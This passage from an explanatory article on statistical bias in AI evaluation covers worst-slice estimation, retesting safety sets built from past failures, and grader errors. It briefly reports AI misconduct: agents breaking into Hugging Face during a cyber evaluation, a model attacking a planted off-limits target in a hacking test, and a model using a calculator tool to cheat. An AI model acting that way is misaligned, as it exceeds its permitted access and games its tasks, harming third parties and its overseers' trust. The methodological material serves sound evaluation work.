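| DINA (model proposes the list) | +58% | +7% | 70% |
| Causal forest (model proposes the list) | +57% | −10% | 98% |

The correction can't prevent the false reports in the last column because it only changes the estimate for a subgroup the search has already returned. Rerunning the full search gave results similar to the fast version's on the fixed list, but gave results about 25% too low for the two methods whose lists change.

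A harder test used 500 patients per trial and a group that the treatment helped, with a true hazard ratio of 0.75. When forest search still flagged a group as harmed, the uncorrected hazard ratio averaged 1.59, which would have made a helpful treatment look harmful. The correction cut the overestimate from 111% to about 18%.

These results are encouraging for slices drawn from a fixed list, though León and Anderson tested treatment effects rather than failure rates. The two versions of the correction also agree less well on a single real dataset than the theory suggests. For the subgroup that forest search found in the breast cancer trial, rerunning the search gave a corrected hazard ratio of 1.94 and the shortcut gave 1.44. An evaluator with time to rerun the search should probably compute both corrections and treat a large difference as a warning.

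### Intervals that hold for every slice

Suppose the worst slice in the running example has 11 failures out of 50. The ordinary 95% confidence interval is

22% ± 1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78/50) = 22% ± 11.5 points

or 10.5% to 33.5%, which misses the true rate of 10%. The same happens whenever the worst slice has 11 or more failures, so the ordinary interval for the worst slice misses in about 61% of discovery sets.

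With a Bonferroni correction for 100 slices, each interval may miss the true failure rate only 0.05% of the time, so 3.48 replaces 1.96 and the interval becomes about 2% to 42%. Like Cherian and Candès's limits, these intervals all contain their slices' true failure rates at once with at least 95% probability, so the worst slice's interval stays valid after selection, however much the slices overlap. The normal approximation is poor this far into the tails, and an exact binomial calculation gives about 6% to 47%.

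An interval this wide says little about the slice's failure rate, but it includes 10%, which agrees with the max-T test.

Zrnic and Fithian developed the zoom correction to avoid widening the interval for slices that had no real chance of showing the highest failure rate. It allows for very large errors in slices far below the top one, which uses almost none of the 5% allowed chance of error, and divides the rest among the close competitors. When one slice is clearly highest, the interval shrinks to the ordinary one.

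The zoom correction makes no difference in the running example. The simple version, which assumes nothing about how slices overlap, improves the lower limit only if some slice's failure rate is more than four Bonferroni half-widths below the winner's. With slices of 50, a half-width is at least 15 points, so the gap would have to be about 59 points. The winner's failure rate is 22%, so no slice can be more than 22 points below it. The zoom correction would help an evaluator with much larger slices.

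The interval covers both the returned slice's failure rate and the truly worst slice's. The method can also list every slice that might be the truly worst. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two language models' answers, it cut the list of models that could have the highest win rate from nine to six. In the running example, the list would contain all 100 slices.

### Intervals that depend on which slice won

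Conditional inference accounts for the slice having been selected because it had the highest observed failure rate. Its observed rate must be above the runner-up's, so it follows a normal distribution around the true rate, with the part below the runner-up's rate cut off. The evaluator then finds the true rates that would make the observed rate a typical draw from this distribution.

The estimate depends heavily on the runner-up's failure count. If the winning slice has 11 failures and the runner-up has 10, the central estimate is about 12%, with a 95% interval from below zero to about 32%. If the runner-up has 9, the central estimate rises to about 18%, although the winning slice's data are the same. Zrnic and Fithian note that intervals of this type have infinite expected length.

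Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's hybrid method prevents such extreme intervals. It uses a small part of the 5% error to build a very wide Bonferroni-type interval, then keeps the conditional interval within it. When a tenth of the error is used this way, the interval in the first case is roughly 0% to 32%. This is shorter than Bonferroni's interval, but its lower limit is no better.

Both methods assume normal noise and a known pattern of correlation between slices. Failure counts in small slices fit these assumptions poorly. When Berman and colleagues tested pass/fail outcomes in small samples, the hybrid intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. Intervals from their own method, based on empirical likelihood (the reweighting approach that Tang and colleagues used for audits), contained it close to 95% of the time. The main tests by Berman and colleagues had only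 two options, so they don't show how well the method would work on a hundred slices.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, get shorter conditional intervals by choosing the winner partly at random. The chance of choosing slice k is proportional to

exp(observed rate of k / (τ × spread of the observed rates))

The evaluator sets τ by deciding how much selection quality to give up. To keep the average loss below q standard deviations of the observed rates, τ should be q divided by ln K. With 100 slices and an average loss of at most half a standard deviation, or 2 points, a slice with an observed failure rate of 22% is about 77 times as likely to be chosen as one at 20%.

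The randomness helps because the evaluator knows exactly how likely each slice was to be selected, given the data. Multiplying the ordinary normal distribution by that probability gives the distribution of the winner's rate after selection, with no sharp cut-off at the runner-up's rate. In Bakshi and colleagues' first example, the standard conditional intervals were about six times as long as theirs. Data splitting gave intervals closer in length to theirs but selected much worse winners.

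Their intervals were also shorter than the zoom correction's, even though they carry a stronger guarantee. A zoom interval contains the true failure rate of the selected slice in 95% of all searches. Suppose a search returns "questions about tax law" for one in a hundred discovery sets, and only when bad luck has inflated the slice's observed failure rate. The zoom interval could be wrong every time that happens and still meet its guarantee. A conditional interval has to be right in 95% of the searches that return the tax-law slice. An evaluator who will act on that slice, for instance by collecting more tax-law training data, has good reason to want the conditional guarantee.

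The evaluator has to accept the first random draw, though, because redrawing until a more interesting slice comes up would be another search.

### Shrinking towards the average

Empirical Bayes estimation pulls each slice's rate towards the overall mean, using the shrinkage formula from earlier and a spread τ estimated from the slices. In the running example, subtracting the noise from the observed variance gives an estimate of τ close to zero, so the worst slice's corrected rate is 10% or 11%, closer to the truth than the bootstrap's 12%.

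The formula does so well here because the slices have similar true failure rates. Suppose 99 slices fail 10% of the time and one fails 40%. The estimated τ is about 3 points, since one unusual slice adds little to the variance of a hundred. The formula therefore attributes most of that slice's excess failures to noise and shrinks its rate to between 15% and 20%, depending on whether the evaluator uses the normal or the beta-binomial version. The uncorrected rate would have been almost exactly right. Berman and colleagues describe the same downward bias in business experiments where one option is far better than the others.

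Shrinking every slice towards the overall mean causes a milder problem when the slices are of different types. Suppose 50 slices of arithmetic questions each fail 2% of the time and 50 slices of law questions each fail 18%, so the overall mean is 10%. If a law slice's observed rate is 18%, shrinkage wrongly lowers it to about 16%. If an arithmetic slice's observed rate is 6% by chance, shrinkage raises it towards 10%, further from the true 2%. Shrinking each slice towards the mean of its own type fixes this, provided the evaluator sets the types without looking at the outcomes.

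A histogram of the observed rates is a useful check before using this method. If one slice's rate is far from the others, the evaluator should report its raw rate alongside the shrunken one. With only a few slices, the estimate of τ is too noisy to rely on.

### The worst group of a given size

An evaluator may care more about whether any sizeable group does badly than about one named slice. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) estimates the worst average result among all groups that make up at least a share α of the data. The groups can be defined by any combination of chosen attributes, such as age and race or the length of a prompt.

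Write μ(Z) for the model's expected failure rate on examples with attributes Z. The worst group of size α consists of the examples with the highest μ(Z), so its failure rate is the average over that top share:

W = η + (1/α) × average of max(μ(Z) − η, 0)

where η is the cut-off that a share α of the examples exceed. Nobody observes μ(Z) directly, so it has to be estimated:

1. Divide the data into several parts and set one aside.
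2. On the other parts, train a second model to predict failure from the attributes, and find the cut-off for its top α of predictions.
3. On the part set aside, average the top α of the predictions.
4. Add the average amount by which the actual outcomes in that top group exceed the predictions.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

Step 4 corrects for errors in the predictions. If the examples above the cut-off make up exactly a fraction α of the part, the predictions cancel out and leave the group's observed failure rate. This works like a holdout rate, so selection doesn't inflate it. But a poor predictor picks the wrong examples, which makes the estimate too low for the truly worst group. Li and colleagues' confidence interval therefore requires the prediction errors to shrink quickly as the amount of data grows.

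The interval also requires expected failure rates to vary smoothly around the cut-off. The running example does not meet this condition because every slice has the same rate. The method's estimate would still average about 10% there, but the interval has no guarantee.

Li and colleagues suggest setting α to the share of the data made up by a group that matters. On data about doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, they use 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. An evaluator can also set the highest acceptable failure rate and find the smallest α for which the worst group of that size stays below it. A small α is reassuring because every larger group also has an acceptable failure rate.

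The result is a failure rate for a group that may have no simple description. A developer could learn that the worst 5% of prompts fail 30% of the time without learning what those prompts have in common.

### Matching the method to the question

The table shows each method's result for a worst slice with 11 failures out of 50, when every slice's true failure rate is 10%. For the hybrid interval, the runner-up slice has 10 failures. The figures for the bootstrap and the worst 1% are averages over many discovery sets.

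| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | Which slice should I look at next? | Nothing more | 22% |
| Bootstrap correction | What is the returned slice's rate? | A search that can be repeated | About 12% |
| Bonferroni or zoom | What are the returned and truly worst slices' rates? | A count of all the slices | 2% to 42% |
| Hybrid | What is the returned slice's rate? | Normal noise with known correlations | 0% to 32% |
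| Empirical Bayes | What is the returned slice's rate? | Slices that resemble each other | 10% or 11% |
| Worst 1% of the data | What is the rate in the worst group of this size? | A good predictor of failure | About 10% |

An evaluator can test whether the returned slice is worse than the rest by checking whether Bonferroni's lower limit is above the overall failure rate, or by using the max-T test, which is usually more powerful. A corrected rate can't show this on its own. The bootstrap's corrected rate of 12% is above the overall 10% only because the correction is incomplete.

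The bootstrap is probably the best default for estimating the returned slice's failure rate when the search uses a fixed list of slices. It doesn't require the slices to be alike, and it changes the estimate little when one slice's failure rate is far above the others. Empirical Bayes is better when there are many similar slices. If both methods are reasonable but disagree by a lot, the estimate depends on the assumptions, and collecting more examples from the slice is the only real remedy.

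The evaluator can also use cross-fitting, which means picking the worst slice on one half of the data, measuring it on the other half, swapping the halves, and averaging the two rates. In Berman and colleagues' simulations with two options and 20 to 100 people, this gave the least biased estimate of the winner until the options differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, beyond which the raw rate was good enough. For failure rates, a difference of that size would be 10% against 43%, for example.

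With a hundred slices, the two searches in cross-fitting usually return different slices, about 99 times in 100 in the running example, so the average of their estimates isn't the failure rate of either slice. It estimates the typical failure rate of slices returned by this kind of search.

### When a fitted model supplies the outcomes

Every method so far assumes that someone ran the model on the examples and graded its actual outputs. Splitting the data doesn't make it safe to replace some of those grades with predictions. An evaluator might do this when grading is expensive, by grading some outputs, training a second model to predict failures, and using its predictions for the rest.

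*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies the problem in research that uses data to choose actions, such as which discount to offer a customer. Researchers can't observe what would have happened under a different choice, so they often estimate it with a fitted model. Of 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from such choices, 53 did this. Some researchers defended the practice by training one model to make the choices and another, on separate data, to judge them.

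This defence fails when both predictors are wrong in the same way. Suppose a failure predictor can use only a prompt's length and whether it contains code. The evaluated model fails often on long prompts and on prompts with code, but no more often on prompts with both. A predictor that adds the two effects will greatly overestimate the failure rate on long prompts with code, so the search returns them as the worst slice. A second predictor of the same kind, trained on the other half of the data, will make the same overestimate and appear to confirm the finding. More data won't remove these errors because they aren't due to chance.

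Bastani and colleagues show that a more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve this. Such models need regularisation, which pulls predictions towards conservative values where data are scarce, and two separately trained models can share that bias. They simulated matching refugees to cities in a setting where no matching could raise employment above the level under random assignment. Estimates from the fitted models still showed gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75% with similar methods. The simulation doesn't show that the published gains were false, and one of the research teams has since produced estimates that don't rely on a fitted outcome model.

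Unlike the refugee researchers, evaluators of AI models can observe the missing outcomes. They can use predictions to choose a slice, then run the model on a random sample of prompts from that slice and grade the outputs. They can then correct the slice's predicted failure rate by the average difference between actual and predicted outcomes in the sample, as in step 4 of Li and colleagues' procedure. This correction is unbiased even when the predictor is poor, provided the evaluators did not use the sampled outcomes to choose the slice or train the predictor.

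## Retesting safety evaluation sets built from past failures

Developers often build safety tests from prompts that an earlier model handled badly. This focuses testing on hard cases and shows before release whether a new model repeats old failures. But choosing individual prompts because they failed creates the same bias as choosing slices with high failure rates. Most language models give varying answers to the same prompt, so some prompts end up in the test only because the one graded output was unusually bad.

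### Why an unchanged model seems to improve

Suppose a developer runs a model once on each of 10,000 prompts. On 5% of the prompts the model fails with probability 0.8, and on the rest with probability 0.02. The expected number of failures is

500 × 0.8 + 9,500 × 0.02 = 400 + 190 = 590

The developer keeps those 590 prompts as a safety test. The model's failure rate on them is 100% by construction. If the developer runs the same model on them again, the expected number of failures is

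400 × 0.8 + 190 × 0.02 ≈ 324

or 55% of the kept prompts. If the developer had given the model a new name in between, the new version would seem to have fixed almost half of the old one's failures.

This is regression to the mean. Of the 266 failures that disappear, 186 come from prompts on which the model rarely fails. The kept set excludes every prompt that the model passed the first time. On a full rerun of all 10,000 prompts, the model would fail about 266 of those, which would offset the failures that disappear and keep its overall failure rate at 5.9%.

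Keeping only prompts that fail twice in a row reduces the drop in failure rate on retesting. About 324 prompts would qualify, and the unchanged model would fail 79% of them on a third run.

### Comparing an old model with a new one

The basic remedy is to ignore the outputs used to select the prompts and generate new outputs from both models on those prompts. Generating several outputs per prompt makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the old model's 55% is about 1.4 percentage points with one output per prompt and 0.6 with five.

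The developer must count failures the same way for both models. If a prompt counts as failed when any of five outputs fails, the old model's rate rises from 55% to 71%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a published example of how prompt and response counts can be confused. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported 4 failures on 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. Because the 4 is a count of prompts, readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses failed.

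Rerunning both models removes the effect of a lucky or unlucky first run, but the prompts still come from the old model's weak spots. The table compares the old model with two hypothetical new ones.

| Model | Failure rate on the 590 kept prompts | Failure rate on all 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, original outputs | 100% | 5.9% |
| Old model, run again | 55% | 5.9% |
| New model that fails more often on every prompt (0.9 and 0.04) | 62% | 8.3% |
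| New model with equally many weak spots, in unrelated places | 5.9% | 5.9% |

A fresh run of the old model is enough to show that the model with the 62% rate is worse. It doesn't correct the comparison with the model in the last row, which is exactly as unsafe as the old one but appears nine times safer. Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion is usually smaller, but it always favours the model whose failures weren't used to build the set.

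For absolute rates, the developer needs a random sample of prompts, including ones the old model passed. A cheaper version keeps all 590 failures, adds a random sample of the 9,410 passes, and weights the two groups by their original shares:

overall rate = 0.059 × rate on old failures + 0.941 × rate on old passes

For the unchanged model, this gives 0.059 × 55% + 0.941 × 2.8%, which is the correct 5.9%. The developer can run any new model on the same two groups and still get an unbiased estimate of its failure rate on the original 10,000 prompts.

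### OpenAI's tests built from difficult conversations

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results on Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI built the set around cases in which its "existing models were not yet giving ideal responses", and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The earlier GPT-5 system card was less clear, calling the set more challenging but also describing its conversations as "representative of production data".

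OpenAI reports older models' scores on the same conversations, so it doesn't compare a new model with the 100% failure rate that results from selecting only past failures. Failure rates on these conversations are still much higher than in ordinary use. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model failed 17.8% of the difficult harassment conversations. On a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's responses would break the harassment policy, which is about 300 times lower.

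A newer model can also do better than its predecessor on the difficult set but worse in the traffic sample. GPT-5.5 did better on the difficult harassment conversations than GPT-5.4 Thinking, which failed 21%. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated a rate of 0.047% for GPT-5.4 Thinking in ordinary traffic, which is lower than the estimate for GPT-5.5. The two traffic estimates used conversations from different periods, and OpenAI calls the method experimental, so they are weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is worse. Still, they make its improvement on the difficult set less convincing.

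For another test in the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI uses scores on selected prompts to estimate the rate of bias in normal traffic. The test measures whether a model gives more stereotyped answers depending on whether the user's name is typically male or female. OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts that produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. It considers them about ten times as hard as normal traffic, so it divides each model's result by 10. A fixed divisor works only if the prompts are ten times as hard for every model. If a newer model has different weaknesses, the prompts may be only three times as hard for it as normal traffic, and dividing by 10 would understate its bias by a factor of about three.

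The Astra card describes a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were expected to refuse less often than Astra because attacker models had designed the prompts to break earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that hadn't supplied any of Astra's training data. Those prompts test whether Astra's training works on unfamiliar attacks, but the set is still tilted against older models.

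Williams, Sheahan and colleagues provide the best evidence on how well evaluation sets built from past failures predict real use, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a uniform random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and used how often it misbehaved to forecast its failure rates. After release, they compared these forecasts with the model's real failure rates.

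Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of one type of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The random sample predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, predicted it correctly in 7, about as many as guessing would. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the researchers work at OpenAI and were testing their own method, but the gap is large.

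The random sample did much less well at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it beat the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories. It was only slightly better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, winning in 11 of 20 categories. The worst forecast, of how often a model would use its calculator tool to cheat, was 21 times too low, mostly because the simulated and real environments differed.

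Random samples also need to be large. At a failure rate of 0.056%, 10,000 responses contain only about 6 failures. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and few outside evaluators could analyse private data on that scale. They also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats, and found that forecasts based on it were weaker but still informative.

### Questions that every leading model got wrong

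Some tests deliberately include only questions that AI models have failed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 expert-level academic questions. The exam's developers tried each question on leading AI models and removed it if any answered correctly, according to Texas A&M University (2026). When the exam came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) attributes these low scores to the filter. By February 2026, the best models had reached 40% to 50%.

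Regression to the mean explains little of that rise. Any model used in the filter had answered every remaining question wrongly at least once, so the filter guaranteed it a starting score of zero. If the three early models were used in the filter, their rerun scores suggest that chance adds a few points, at most 8.

The filter distorts comparisons between the models used in it and later ones. Suppose two models can each answer 30% of the submitted questions, but not the same 30%. If only one of them is used in the filter, it will score about zero on the remaining questions, while the other may still score around 30%. The early models' low scores therefore exaggerate how much worse they are than later models, by an amount that depends on how much overlap there is between the questions each can answer. Comparisons between later models that weren't used in the filter don't have this problem.

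### When the grader is wrong

So far, every recorded failure has been real. Suppose instead that a model truly fails on 2% of 10,000 prompts, and that the grader catches 90% of failures (its sensitivity) but also wrongly flags 2% of acceptable outputs (its false alarms). The grader will flag

200 × 0.9 = 180 real failures and 9,800 × 0.02 = 196 acceptable outputs

Although the grader judges 98% of all outputs correctly, 52% of the outputs in a test set built from its flags are not failures.

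The share of mislabeled outputs grows as models improve. If the true failure rate falls to 0.5%, the same grader flags 45 real failures and 199 acceptable outputs, so 82% of the new set is mislabeled.

Repeated runs remove random false alarms, but not prompts that the grader marks wrongly every time. A February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests that check a model's code, illustrates this. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

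They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

Those 82 or so faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500, and the true share may be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Selecting problems that o3 often failed raised the share to 59% among the 138 audited. An evaluator who used those 138 problems to identify o3's weaknesses would have been studying faulty tests more than half the time.

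OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. NeuronFeed, a news site, reports that OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that test's 731 public tasks. Because this figure covers the whole public set, it is more fairly compared with the 16% than with the 59%.

Wrong answer keys can accumulate in the same way. Suppose 5% of the questions submitted to an exam have a wrong key, and models can answer 80% of the others. A filter that keeps only failed questions will remove most of the sound ones and almost none of those with a wrong key, so about 21% of the remaining questions will have wrong keys. The research organisation FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam and judged about 29% of its biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The filter probably isn't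 the only cause, since the exam's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

Held-out data doesn't protect against a grader that is consistently wrong about one slice. Suppose the true failure rate on translation requests is 2%, but the grader also wrongly flags 15% of acceptable translations because the source text contains offensive words. The measured failure rate is then about 17% on both the discovery and holdout sets. Statistical tests on these measurements won't reveal the error, because the grader really does flag this slice more often.

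Something similar happened with GPT-5.5. On the difficult conversations about hate, its failure rate appeared to rise to 13.2%, from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text with disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations. If OpenAI had trained the model to avoid these "failures", the model might have started refusing legitimate translations.

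People should therefore read some of the flagged outputs in a slice before anyone confirms it. In the translation example, only about 1 in 9 flagged outputs is a real failure, so reading 20 would be enough to expose the problem. People should also read some outputs that the grader passed. In the first example, the grader misses 20 of the 200 real failures, and a set built only from flagged outputs would exclude them.

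Using two graders helps if they make different mistakes. If each has the error rates above and they err independently, the outputs that both flag would include 162 real failures and only about 4 false ones. Two language models with similar training may make the same mistakes, and then the second adds little.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the true criterion for a failure from the judge used to approximate it. They also separate the judge that marks a response from the scorer that picks which response to mark. If one judge does both jobs, it tends to pick its own false positives. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs at random would find at least one "failure" among 50 harmless responses 64% of the time. The same effect inflates the measured success rate of attacks in red teaming, where testers deliberately try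 to make a model produce harmful outputs.

### What a clean retest can show

Evaluators who drop every failure that doesn't recur, to guard against chance findings and grader errors, risk discarding a real but rare harm. If a slice's true failure rate is 2%, a retest of 50 prompts will show no failures 36% of the time.

The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result. Suppose a retest has n independent prompts and no failures. A true rate of p produces that result with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

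p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 0 failures in 50 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. If the 50 prompts are 10 questions in 5 wordings each, they may count as only 10 independent prompts, which would raise the limit to 26%.

The same problem arises with single prompts. In the opening example, a developer could rerun the model five times on each of the 590 kept prompts and drop those on which it never fails again. This would remove about 172 of the 190 prompts on which the model rarely fails and almost none of the others. But prompts of this kind do a lot of harm together, even though each one is unlikely to cause another failure. They caused 190 of the original 590 failures, almost a third.

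Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities, a high failure rate p and an acceptable rate half as large. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the high rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the high rate is 1%, a clean result on AdvBench multiplies the odds of the high rate by 0.07, so an evaluator who started at even odds would then give it a probability of 7%. If the high rate is 0.1%, the multiplier is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 43%.

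| Failure rate of concern | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |

A single failure can also be weaker evidence than it seems. If the rate of concern is 1%, about 5 failures should turn up in 520 prompts, so finding only one favours the lower rate. With 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure if the rate of concern is above roughly 0.13%, and weaker if it is below. However, a genuine, reproducible failure proves that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no number of clean results can rule out.

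These figures apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate elsewhere unless there is a reason to connect the two. This matters for sets built from an old model's failures, because a new model may pass every prompt in the set and still fail on others.

One test in the Astra card has this limitation. OpenAI designed it after an incident in July 2026 in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The test gives a model very hard hacking problems and plants an easier target that the model isn't supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. OpenAI cautions that Astra's result doesn't show it would respect every boundary in real use, because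 the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard challenges.

### Acting before a slice is confirmed

An evaluator often has to decide what to do about a slice before the retest is finished. Kaur's rule for deciding whether to release a model fits this case too. Let L be the cost of ignoring a real weakness divided by the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile when

odds that the weakness is real > 1/L

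If ignoring a real weakness and acting on one that isn't real are equally harmful, the evaluator should act only when the weakness is more likely real than not. If ignoring a real weakness would be 100 times as harmful, a probability of about 1% is enough to act.

L depends on the response as well as on the harm. Having people read more of the conversations in a slice takes little effort, so it makes sense even for doubtful findings. A temporary filter is more disruptive because it also blocks some legitimate requests. Retraining the model or delaying its release is much more disruptive and needs better evidence, unless the possible harm is extreme. Almost any response can wait for the holdout result if the model seems to tell poor jokes in a slice, but a temporary filter shouldn't wait if the model seems to give useful help with a dangerous pathogen.

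Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that such a slice has a true failure rate of 2%, and otherwise expects the 0.1% rate seen in the rest of the data. The odds are 0.25, above the threshold of 0.01 for L = 100, so the evaluator adds a filter. The evaluator then retests the slice on 50 prompts and finds no failures. This multiplies the odds by (0.98/0.999)⁵⁰, or 0.38, and leaves a probability of about 9% that the weakness is real. The odds are still above 0.01, so the filter should stay. They would fall below 0.01 only after 168 prompts in total without a failure.

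Before the retest, the evaluator can calculate how many independent prompts to run and commit to removing the filter if none of them produces a failure. The retest has to run on the model without the filter, because the filter itself could prevent failures.
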